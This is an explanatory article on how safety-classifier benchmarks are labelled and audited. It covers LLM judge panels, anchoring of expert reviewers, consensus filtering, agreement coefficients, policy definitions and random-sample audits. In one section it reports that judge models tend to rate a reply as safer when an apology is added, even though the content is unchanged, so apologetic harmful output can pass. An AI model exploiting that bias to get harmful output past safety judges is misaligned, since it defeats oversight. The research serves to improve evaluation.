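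Slang also changes over time. Alloula and colleagues collected another 194 English prompts that refer to words or events from after July 2024, near the training cutoff of many of the models. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the models' average F1 by 0.06. Explanations did not consistently help on the 779 multilingual prompts, probably because most of the models could already interpret the terms. A classifier can therefore score well on an old test set and still misread current slang. Human annotators may need the explanations as much as the models do.

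### Labelling by three models

Choi and colleagues labeled their items using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. They chose models from different developers to reduce the chance that all three would misread a term in the same way. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful". An item stayed in the dataset only if at least two models chose the same category.

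| Subject | All three agreed | Two agreed | No two agreed (discarded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 75.6% | 22.4% | 2.0% |
| Healthcare | 50.5% | 41.2% | 8.3% |
| Law | 68.7% | 27.7% | 3.6% |
| All 26,460 generated items | 64.3% | 30.9% | 4.8% |

The models' written reasons show how fragile a two-to-one vote can be. One prompt asked for a strategy to profit from tiny delays in currency prices. Gemini and Claude labelled it as fraud, and Qwen labelled it as harmless. For a reply that set out such a strategy, Qwen chose fraud, while Gemini and Claude chose harmless. The voting rule therefore labelled the request as harmful and the reply as harmless.

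Another prompt was a question about how to perform a standard wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two models classified it as "unqualified professional advice", so its majority label is harmful, though many doctors would probably disagree.

### The experts' check

Three experts, who all worked at a bank and co-wrote the paper, then reviewed the 964 finance items in the test set. They saw the topic, the prompt and the models' label for it, "safe" or "unsafe". Each expert chose a label in the first round, and they checked one another's decisions in the second. The majority label became final, even if it contradicted the models. The experts' final labels and the models' labels had a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies, where 1 is perfect agreement.

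Choi and colleagues take these very high figures as support for the labels in medicine and law as well, but there are several reasons for doubt.

The experts saw the models' answer before giving their own, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence that it was right. As authors, they also knew how the dataset was made and had an interest in its quality. The appendix describing the procedure does not report how often they agreed with one another before the second round.

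The experts also applied a narrower rule than the models did, marking a prompt unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal behaviour or a way around the law. That rule suits finance, where nearly all the harmful items concern fraud or other crime. It would not suit medicine, where the largest harmful category in the full dataset is unqualified professional advice (1,094 of 4,022 harmful items), because asking for medical advice is rarely illegal.

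No doctor or lawyer checked the other 1,311 items, which make up 58% of the test set, so ExpGuard's published F1 of 0.912 on medical prompts measures agreement with a vote of three language models. A high kappa in finance is weak evidence that the unchecked labels are accurate, because the three models agreed most in finance. Healthcare had about four times finance's share of items on which no two models agreed, and in another 41% of healthcare items, one model disagreed with the other two.

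The check did not cover accuracy either. One reply in the dataset, about disguising evidence from a gunshot wound, is labeled "unsafe". The technique it names is actually a forensic term for the marks gunpowder leaves on skin.

### Anchoring and blind review

People who see a plausible answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured its effect on labelling in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers.

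The main task was to mark which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or as highlighted answers on the screen. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels in the group without suggestions and between 81% and 87% in the groups that saw them.

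The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same. Llama 3.1 had a similar gain when people reviewed its suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster.

Some of the new agreement may have been an improvement, since a person choosing among 20 themes can miss one that applies. The workers were not experts, and the themes were more subjective than a question about illegality, so bankers may be harder to sway. Still, once people have seen a model's labels, their agreement with it cannot show how good those labels were.

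Other experiments suggest that the strength of the effect depends on the task and the person. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked pre-filled labels on tables of emissions data had only a weak tendency to under-report errors. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they let fewer mistakes pass. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), video annotators accepted only 24.2% of a model's suggested segments unchanged but never deleted one. They may have made all their edits within a structure the model supplied.

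*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) presents evidence that a model's hints do little harm. Annotators of hateful images and text agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.59 when they saw the hints and 0.57 on 500 new samples without them, so the hints did not make them agree much more. Because this kappa measures only agreement among annotators, it does not show whether the hints moved them towards the model's answers.

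In a blind review, the reviewer sees the item and the policy, but not the models' label, the label the item's writer intended or any colleague's decision, so these can't influence the reviewer's answer. Each reviewer records an answer before discussion and adjudication, and the evaluator calculates agreement from those first answers. Ideally, the reviewers had no part in building the dataset.

If reviewers have already seen the models' labels, an evaluator can still estimate how much this influenced them by having new reviewers label a random sample blind. If the new reviewers agree with the models much less often, anchoring probably produced some of the earlier agreement. For ExpGuard, the most useful step would be to have outside doctors and lawyers blindly label a random sample of the medical and legal items. The sample size would depend on how small an error rate the evaluator wants to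 detect.

### What happens to disputed items

Consensus filtering discards items on which labellers disagree. This removes some items that have no clear answer under the policy, which would add noise to any score. But it also removes items whose correct answer is hard to find. A classifier is likely to make more mistakes on those too, especially if it is a language model with training similar to the labellers', so filtering makes the test easier.

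The effect of discarding disputed items on measured accuracy depends on how many are discarded. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of undisputed items and 60% of disputed ones. Its measured accuracy after discarding the disputed items is 90%, but its true accuracy is 88.6% if 4.8% of items are disputed and 78.6% if 38% are.

The loss of 4.8% in ExpGuard would therefore matter little by itself, but Choi and colleagues also removed any item whose majority label contradicted its intended one, such as a prompt that GPT-4o wrote to be harmful but at least two models labelled harmless. Some of these prompts probably were harmless. Others may have hidden their purpose from the models behind jargon, which is the kind of item the dataset was meant to contain. The published filtering statistics do not include a separate count of these removals.

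Requiring agreement on a single category also removes items that all three models label unsafe but assign to three different categories. Such items may be common, since 35% of the harmful items in GuardZoo belong to more than one category.

Some difficult items remained in the test set. Choi and colleagues ran four existing classifiers on their test prompts. All four were right on 61.5% of the prompts, and at least three were wrong on 14.4%. That 14.4% may include prompts with wrong reference labels as well as hard prompts, so it would be a good place to look for labelling errors.

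Mo and colleagues kept disputed items when they relabelled all of GuardZoo. In the first phase, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each classified every item as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, identified which of 15 categories applied. A label became final only if all three models agreed on both points, which happened for 20,133 items. In the second phase, the other 12,327 items (38%) went to human annotators, who received the category definitions and examples. Under the same unanimity rule, 35.7% of ExpGuard's generated items would have been disputed.

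Sending disputed items to people keeps the hard items in the test, but the results then depend heavily on those people's labels. Mo and colleagues describe a team of 20 to 30 trained annotators who had to pass an exam, with daily checks of random samples, but they do not report how often two annotators agreed on the same item. The other 62% of the labels come from models alone, although the paper calls the benchmark human-annotated. If all three models make the same mistake, the item never reaches a person. A blind human check of some unanimous items would give an estimate of how often that happens.

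Evaluators can also record which items were disputed and report scores for them separately. This shows whether two classifiers differ on clear violations or only on borderline ones. Filtering out disputed items hides that difference and can make the labels look more reliable than the annotators were. In the study of hateful images and text, filtering raised kappa from below 0.6 to 0.94, with or without hints.

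### How well language models label

Both datasets rely on language models as labellers, often called judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, compared 11 judges with trained human annotators. The task was to decide which of two replies to the same prompt was safer, or to declare a tie. Overall agreement with the human majority ranged from 62% to 71%, but it varied by category:

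| Category | Pairs of replies | Agreement with people, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 1,152 | 66–78% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 64–70% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 47–73% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50–61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47–59% |

For child sexual abuse material, two human specialists agreed with each other 97% of the time, so ambiguity in the task does not fully explain the model judges' lower agreement there. The results probably understate what current models can do, because the judges date from 2024 and had less guidance than the human annotators. The annotators were also encouraged to choose the better-written reply when two were equally safe, while the judges were instructed to call a tie. Even so, agreement varied between categories, so a single overall figure is not good evidence that every label is reliable.

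Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested whether judges respond to superficial features, which they call artifacts. They added an apology to the start of a reply and asked the judges which version was safer. The content was otherwise the same, so the right answer was a tie. Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. A model that apologises and then supplies harmful material could therefore get a "safe" label.

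In more realistic comparisons between two different models' replies, adding an apology changed a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29. Extra length and a friendly closing offer of help had little effect. Most judges penalised fake citations. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably better at ignoring artifacts, so an evaluator has to test both agreement with people and resistance to artifacts.

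A panel of judges helps if their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three models partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. The majority vote was much steadier than most single judges, though it remained sensitive to apologies and to the order in which items were presented. ExpGuard and GuardZoo both use models from different developers, but this cannot cancel a bias that most of the models share. Order does not matter when a model labels one item at a time, but an apology could still affect its label.

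Judges can also fail to adapt when an organisation's policy differs from the usual one. Alloula and colleagues gave their 13 judges two altered policies. One classed all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other classed even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, more than 15% of the labels should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%. Measured against the standard policy, they did about as well without being shown it.

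The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not involve ordinary ideas of safety. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified texts about sport almost perfectly. But some judges still flagged 15% to 45% of ordinary harmful prompts, even though the rule allowed them.

These findings seem to conflict with the Bluesky study, where detailed rules roughly halved the models' flagging rates. The results may differ because Bluesky's rules narrowed familiar categories, while the altered policies reversed the usual answer for whole groups of items.

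Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" more than doubled the number of labels that changed. The neutral wording raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) from 57.5% to 68.1% for prompts under the policy on self-harm and sexual content, but lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4% for replies under the stricter policy.

If a judge model ignores the written policy, its labels reflect whatever its developer trained it to flag as unsafe. A classifier with similar training will match those labels and score well, even if it ignores the policy too. Before using a judge, an evaluator can have both people and the judge label a small set of items under two versions of the policy, then check whether the judge's labels change on the same items as the human labels.

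## Measuring how far annotators agree

Two annotators working from the same policy should reach roughly the same labels. Otherwise, a classifier's score depends on which annotator the evaluator hired. To measure agreement, evaluators have two or more annotators label the same items independently, then calculate how closely the labels match.

### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that annotators can agree by chance. Two people who choose between "harmful" and "harmless" by tossing coins will agree half the time. If each of them calls a random 95% of items harmless, they will agree on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that a raw agreement of 90% is then worse than chance.

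Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when two annotators label the same items:

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

*A*ₒ is the raw agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For a yes-or-no label, suppose the first annotator calls a share *p* of the items harmful and the second calls a share *q* harmful. If they labelled independently at those rates, the share of items they would be expected to agree on is *A*ₑ = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

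Fleiss' kappa extends the formula to more than two annotators. Every item needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different items. For each item, the evaluator calculates the share of label pairs that match. With three annotators, a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs matches. *A*ₒ is the average of these scores. *A*ₑ is calculated from the pooled labels. If a share *p* of them are "harmful", then *A*ₑ = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

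Pooling matters when one annotator is stricter than another. Cohen's kappa allows for the difference in strictness when it estimates chance agreement, which makes the result slightly higher, while Fleiss' kappa, which pools the annotators' labels, counts the difference fully as disagreement. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled approach for most labelling projects, because a single annotator often labels most of the items and researchers need to know whether someone else would have labelled them the same way. In practice the two approaches give similar values, and the gap shrinks as annotators are added.

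Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, again from pooled labels. Alpha still works when some annotators skip items, and it allows for degrees of disagreement. On a scale of safe, borderline and unsafe, an evaluator could count safe against borderline as half a disagreement, though the result then depends on the chosen weights. With yes-or-no labels and many items, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, equates alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that alpha approaches the pooled version of kappa.

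| Measure | Annotators | Handles missing labels | Allows degrees of disagreement | Chance agreement based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Pairs | No | No | Nothing |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Only in a weighted version | Each annotator's own labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several, with equal numbers per item | No | No | All labels pooled |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | All labels pooled |

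### When harm is rare

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and disagree on 20 of them, with each annotator marking as harmful 10 items that the other marks as harmless. The table compares a sample in which harm is rare with one in which half the items are harmful.

| | Rare harm | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first says harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says harmful | 10 | 10 |
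| Both say harmless | 970 | 490 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 96.08% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |

In the first sample, each annotator calls 20 items harmful, or 2%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49. In the second sample, each annotator calls half the items harmful, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96. Fleiss' kappa and alpha give the same values to two decimal places.

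Statisticians disagree about whether the low kappa is fair. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox and recommend a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but chance agreement for a yes-or-no label is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items that annotators call harmful. AC1 is 0.98 for the rare-harm sample and 0.96 for the balanced one. Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified, because annotators who label almost everything harmless will agree often even if they cannot recognise the rare category.

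For safety labels, Artstein and Poesio have the better argument. In the rare-harm sample, 30 items were called harmful by at least one annotator, but only 10 by both. Suppose instead that they had agreed on no harmful items, with each annotator flagging 10 different items and neither flagging the other 980. Raw agreement would still be 98% and AC1 still 0.98, but kappa would fall to −0.01. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several coefficients and finds the same pattern: when all the agreement falls in one category, kappa can turn negative while AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

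Zec and colleagues' example in support of AC1 has this problem too. Three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. But one evaluator put no trials in the "community" category, and the other two put four and six there, so those two could have agreed on at most four. A high AC1 would mislead anyone who needed to find the community trials.

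Positive agreement is a more direct measure that ignores the items both annotators call harmless. It is twice the number of items that both call harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" labels from both annotators. In the rare-harm sample it is 20 / 40 = 0.50, and in the balanced sample it is 980 / 1,000 = 0.98. This is also one annotator's F1 when scored against the other. When harm is rare, kappa is close to positive agreement. The user guide of GATE, a text-processing toolkit, suggests reporting positive and negative agreement for each category alongside kappa.

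As Zec and colleagues point out, kappa changes with prevalence even if the annotators' skill does not. Suppose each of two annotators catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa will be about 0.78 if half the items are harmful, but about 0.27 if only one in a hundred is. A kappa measured on a half-harmful benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well the same people would agree on live traffic, and ranking two datasets by kappa is unfair when their shares of harmful items differ.

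Rare harm also makes the estimate less precise. Even with 1,000 items, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for the kappa of 0.49, compared with about 0.94 to 0.98 for the balanced sample. Artstein and Poesio report a rule of thumb from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, that each category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. By that rule, a sample needs 20 items when half are harmful but 12,500 when 2% are. Evaluators usually include extra suspected violations instead of labeling that many items, then weight the results to match real traffic.

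Researchers have not agreed on how high a coefficient must be. Many treat 0.8 as good and 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, though Krippendorff later called 0.8 a low standard. A scale popular in medicine describes 0.4 to 0.6 as "moderate". Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Because the same 20 disagreements can give either 0.49 or 0.96, a published coefficient is hard to interpret without the counts used to calculate it. Those counts should cover each category separately. *Measuring agreement among several raters* warns that an overall kappa can hide poor agreement on one category.

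### Shared mistakes and defensible disagreements

Two annotators can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose a policy forbids users from selling prescription medicines to each other, and 30 of the 60 harmful items in a sample involve such sales. If both annotators label these sales harmless and agree on every other item, their kappa is 1, but each has missed at least half of the harmful items.

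The way annotation is organised can make shared mistakes more likely. Krippendorff, as summarised by Artstein and Poesio, advises using at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently from written instructions that do not change during the test. Long-standing collaborators are a poor choice because their agreement may come from knowing the project's purpose rather than from following the instructions. The same may be true of the agreement behind ExpGuard's kappa of 0.89.

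*PolicyShiftGuard* asked reviewers to apply policies to images without seeing the reference labels. It concluded that an item can have a sound label and still be easy to misjudge when a small clause in the policy changes the right answer.

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, looked for shared mistakes and reasonable disagreements in the site's moderation decisions. One model proposed removing or approving each post. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then received the post, the rules and the proposed decision. It had to cite a rule, indicate whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and grade the proposal as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

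In a random sample of 26,902 model decisions from 398 communities, about 6% matched the human moderators' decision but had no basis in the written rules. An evaluation that measures agreement with moderators would count all of these as correct. The model also approved some posts that moderators removed, which a normal evaluation would count as misses. The auditing model judged 79.8% of these approvals defensible. Some moderators had applied unwritten community norms, and in other cases the rules supported either decision.

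The 79.8% may be too high because it includes decisions that were only plausibly defensible, and because a language model shown a proposed decision may tend to justify it. O'Herlihy and Català's headline comparison is also uneven. They contrast an F1 of 45.7% with a defensible share of 92.3%, but the share covers all decisions, including easy approvals that F1 leaves out.

A further experiment gives better evidence that unclear rules cause disagreement. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions using three versions of one community's rules, from brief to detailed. As the rules became more detailed, the share of ambiguous cases fell by 10.8 percentage points, while the share of defensible decisions stayed about the same. They do not conclude that every rule should be longer, because Reddit keeps some rules general to cover new situations, and very specific rules can create loopholes.

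### One written rule or a range of opinions

The meaning of a disagreement depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Prescriptive annotation asks everyone to apply one written rule, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own judgment, so a disagreement may reflect a real difference in belief. A low kappa is therefore a warning in a prescriptive project, but may only reflect divided opinion in a descriptive one.

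Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed written guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

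Annotators who received the short definition, which was about as long as those in many deployed taxonomies, disagreed about as often as those giving a personal opinion, and on mostly the same posts. This suggests that they relied on their own views. The guidelines raised agreement sharply, but a clear but badly chosen rule would also produce high agreement, and the experiment did not test whether annotators using the guidelines identified the right posts as hateful.

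Platforms mostly take the prescriptive approach. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, companies write policies that leave frontline reviewers little room for personal judgment, and reviewers pass difficult cases to specialists. This approach makes decisions more predictable for users and lets critics read and challenge the rules. It also lets whoever writes the rules decide whose idea of harm counts.

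That choice matters because views of harm differ between groups. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. Opinions on sexually explicit language varied widely across eight countries, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful.

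A majority vote can hide these differences. Suppose that a fifth of annotators belong to a group that recognises a phrase as a threat, and nobody else does. Most members of a randomly chosen three-person panel will flag the phrase only about 10% of the time. The dataset will usually label it harmless, so a classifier's decision to flag it will count as a false positive. Recording the split helps only if the panel is large. Röttger and colleagues note that representing a population's views on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One study they cite used 641 people to label 15 examples.

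*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) adds misunderstanding of the task as a third source of disagreement, alongside unclear policies and differences in values. For example, annotators may judge the user's request when the instructions ask about the reply. A majority vote treats all three problems the same way, but each needs a different response. Misunderstandings call for better training, unclear policies for clearer wording, and differences in values for a discussion of whose views should count.

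Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple model of each annotator's labeling habits. They listed 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", and used a text-embedding model to mark which ones appeared in each text. Each annotator's model predicts their label from those concepts. It assumes that a text is safe unless some concept counts against it, so a reader can see which concepts led that annotator to label a text unsafe. These models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with an accuracy above 80%.

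Applying the method to DICES, a set of safety ratings from people of varied backgrounds, showed that demographic groups differed systematically in which safety concerns they put first. The models describe patterns in the labels but do not prove what an annotator was thinking. They also cannot always separate ambiguity from differences in values, because clarifying a vague word such as "offensive" often means choosing one group's view of it. *PluriHarms (2026)* notes that DICES does not deliberately include the prompts most likely to divide people. That study selected such prompts and recorded more of the annotators' traits.

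Even a detailed policy may not settle contested items. Majumdar and colleagues took Bluesky posts on which two models reading the same policy had disagreed. The models tended to cite different rules. When people judged which model had made the better decision, their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. It was 0.25 when they judged which model had better support in the policy. These figures would be misleading as a measure of agreement in moderation generally, because the study left out the easy posts, on which the models agreed.

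A company can use both approaches at different stages. Before writing a policy, it can usefully ask a varied group for personal opinions to learn where people differ and whom a proposed rule would overrule. Once the company has chosen a rule, the labels for testing a classifier should follow it, and annotators who object can record their disagreement in a separate field.

### Three people and three models with the same definition

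Berlin and Swanda take the prescriptive approach as far as they can. They argue that people cannot keep all the rules of their long definitions in mind while labelling, and they tested this on 392 conversations from HarmBench. Four people labelled every conversation using the full definitions, and the main comparison uses the same three throughout. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same documents. The table shows how often each trio failed to reach a unanimous intent label.

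| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 | People, of 392 | Models, of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 | about 33 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 | about 15 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 | about 5 |

The models were more consistent in every category, but for harassment and hate speech the difference was only a few conversations. The large gap is in non-violent crime, and piracy may explain much of it. The definition covers piracy, yet when a user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free, three of the four annotators did not mark it as a crime. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. If the annotator who flagged them was among the three in the comparison, piracy could account for most of the 118 split decisions, and a single reminder to the annotators that it counts as a crime might have removed most of the gap.

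The piracy requests also show that a majority can be wrong, since a majority vote among the four people would have labelled them harmless despite the written definition.

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models gave different intent labels. One of the two common errors they found by the human annotators was choosing a single category when several applied. For instance, annotators marked one conversation as financial harm but not also as non-violent crime. In another example, two of the four annotators did not mark a request for a racist note to a classmate as harassment, probably because they thought of it as hate speech.

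The second error was reacting to alarming language without applying the definition's tests. Two annotators labelled a request for a bomb threat as harassment, although the definition requires a real, identifiable target and the request had none. Some annotators also flagged political criticism of public figures.

Better procedures might prevent some of these errors. The models received one category's definition at a time and answered separately for each, so they could not treat the categories as alternatives. A form that asks people a yes-or-no question about every category would reduce the first error. Berlin and Swanda think that training would reduce the second but that retraining people after every revision would cost too much.

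Vote counts alone cannot distinguish an annotator's error from a gap in the rules. Only one of the four annotators flagged the film request as a crime, and only one flagged as hate speech a request for an article minimising a genocide. The definition clearly supported the lone annotator in the first case, but Berlin and Swanda found that the hate speech definition did not address genocide denial. Somebody has to read the item and the policy together to find out which problem occurred.

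Annotators who unanimously depart from the definition may be right to do so. The first version of the harassment definition missed 26 HarmBench conversations that the human labels counted as harassment. Most were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, which the definition excluded as political criticism. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Such consistent disagreement with the definition may point to a flaw in it, even though all 23 labels are mistakes under a strictly prescriptive view.

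### How the definition changes the labels

Berlin and Swanda also tested the effect of changing the definition while keeping the model the same. GPT-5.4 labelled the 392 conversations using six definitions of each category: four published by OpenAI, Llama Guard 3, the benchmark AILuminate and NVIDIA's Aegis, plus Cisco's short paragraph and its full document. For non-violent crime, any two of the sets of labels compared, including the human labels, differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. For hate speech, the range was only 3 to 20. Most of the short definitions describe hate speech as targeting protected characteristics, but they differ on whether non-violent crime includes hacking, drugs or copyright.

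HarmBench names its categories but gives no rules for the boundaries between them. This affects anyone who uses the categories as reference labels. Software that tests AI systems for weaknesses, such as Promptfoo and Garak, also reuses HarmBench's material.

The last experiment used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, Berlin and Swanda selected 200 suspected violations and 1,000 conversations that were probably harmless, then weighted the results to match the share of violations in real traffic. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once with Cisco's paragraph and once with the full definition. The table gives the number of disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations for each version.

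| Model | Harassment, intent | Non-violent crime, intent | Hate speech, content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 2.5 → 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 12.1 → 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 8.1 → 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 4.1 → 2.4 |

The full definition reduced disagreement in every cell. The largest fall, from 22.9 to 0.4, is the 57-fold improvement reported in the paper's abstract. That reduction is unusually large; for the same label, it was about 24-fold for GPT-5.4 and 7-fold for GPT-5.4 Nano. The 57-fold figure is also imprecise, because the ends of the two confidence intervals give reductions from about 20-fold to over 300-fold. For Gemini's hate speech labels, the intervals before and after overlap almost completely.

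The long document helps because it specifies how to label cases that the paragraph leaves open, such as fiction with no real target, insults aimed at the chatbot, and security questions with both lawful and criminal uses. It helped Nano, the smallest model, less. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus on the combined label, Nano flagged a conversation that Opus did not, often because it matched a harmful keyword and did not apply the exception that followed. Among the three strongest models, 191 disagreements remained. The largest groups concerned role-play aimed at real people, slurs in educational contexts, and abuse of the user by the assistant.

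These are raw disagreement rates, so they have the same weakness as the 98% agreement in the worked example. Under the full harassment definition, a conversation should be flagged only when every required element is unmistakably present. A narrower definition produces fewer flags, which leaves fewer cases where the models could disagree. If two models each flag 5 conversations per 1,000, a disagreement rate of 0.4 per 1,000 gives a kappa of about 0.96. If each flags only 0.5 per 1,000, the same rate gives about 0.6. Some categories had very few positive cases, with as few as 16 for harassment under the full definition. The improvement is probably real, since the definition resolves specific disputes, but a 57-fold fall in disagreements does not mean that the models became 57 times better at recognising the same harassment.

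Outside researchers cannot easily check the results because the full definitions are unpublished. Other teams can repeat the method with their own long definitions, but they cannot test whether these ones are sound. Berlin and Swanda also work for a company that uses these definitions in its products.

The models may also agree because they share biases. Four of the six come from OpenAI, and even models from competing companies are trained on much of the same public text. The definitions also favour agreement between models. Cisco's process runs several leading models on sample conversations, finds where they disagree, and has an AI system draft changes to the definitions, which a person approves or rejects. Repeating this produces definitions that such models apply in the same way. The revisions did not use HarmBench or WildChat, so the models were not tested on conversations used to write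 the definitions, but human annotators had to follow wording tuned to models.

Cisco reviewed 91 cases, all of them conversations on which the human and model majorities differed, so it could not find mistakes that both majorities made.

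## Auditing labels by random sampling

Annotators who make the same mistake still agree with each other, so agreement measures cannot show how many labels are wrong. To measure that, an evaluator has to check labels against the written policy. Checking every label usually costs too much, so in a label audit the evaluator checks a random sample and draws conclusions about the rest.

Few dataset builders audit their labels well. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examined 298 papers on text datasets that people wrote or labeled. About half reported agreement between annotators, but only 18% reported an error rate. The median sample used to estimate those error rates was 200 items, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

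### The procedure

1. Fix the unit, meaning the thing that the audit counts as right or wrong. An error in one unit should say little about errors in the next. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, therefore prefer to count a whole image rather than each object marked in it. For a chatbot test set, the unit will usually be a conversation.

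2. Define an error before looking at any items. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that attackers try to hijack, counts an agent's run as correct only if every step in it has the right label. Such a rule is strict. If a conversation carries ten labels, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 9.6% of conversations will contain an error. The definition also has to cover items that the policy does not settle. If reviewers find 8 wrong labels and 6 undecidable ones among 200, the error rate is 4% or 7%, depending on the rule.

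3. Draw at random from a complete list. Software should pick the items using a recorded seed so that someone else can repeat the draw, and the auditor should not swap out awkward items. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), which tests whether models can verify decisions made under written rules, drew 400 of its 6,913 pairs of cases this way, giving each pair the same chance.

4. Review blind, to avoid the anchoring described earlier. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, reviewers who saw the reference labels called 95% of them reasonable. Reviewers who judged the images without seeing the labels matched them on only 88% of items in one part of the benchmark and 90% in the other. Anchoring may explain some of the gap, though the policies are also hard to apply. The blind figures include the reviewers' own slips, so they are not the share of correct labels either.

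5. Adjudicate the differences. A senior reviewer reads the item and the policy and decides whether the label or the reviewer was wrong. This matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of these but also reject 2% of the correct ones. Counting every rejection as a label error would give a rate of 6.4%. In AgentDrift, an automatic screener objected to many of the harmless runs that were built to look suspicious, and a manual check found that the screener was mistaken.

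6. Compute an interval for the error rate in the whole batch, using the number of errors in the sample.

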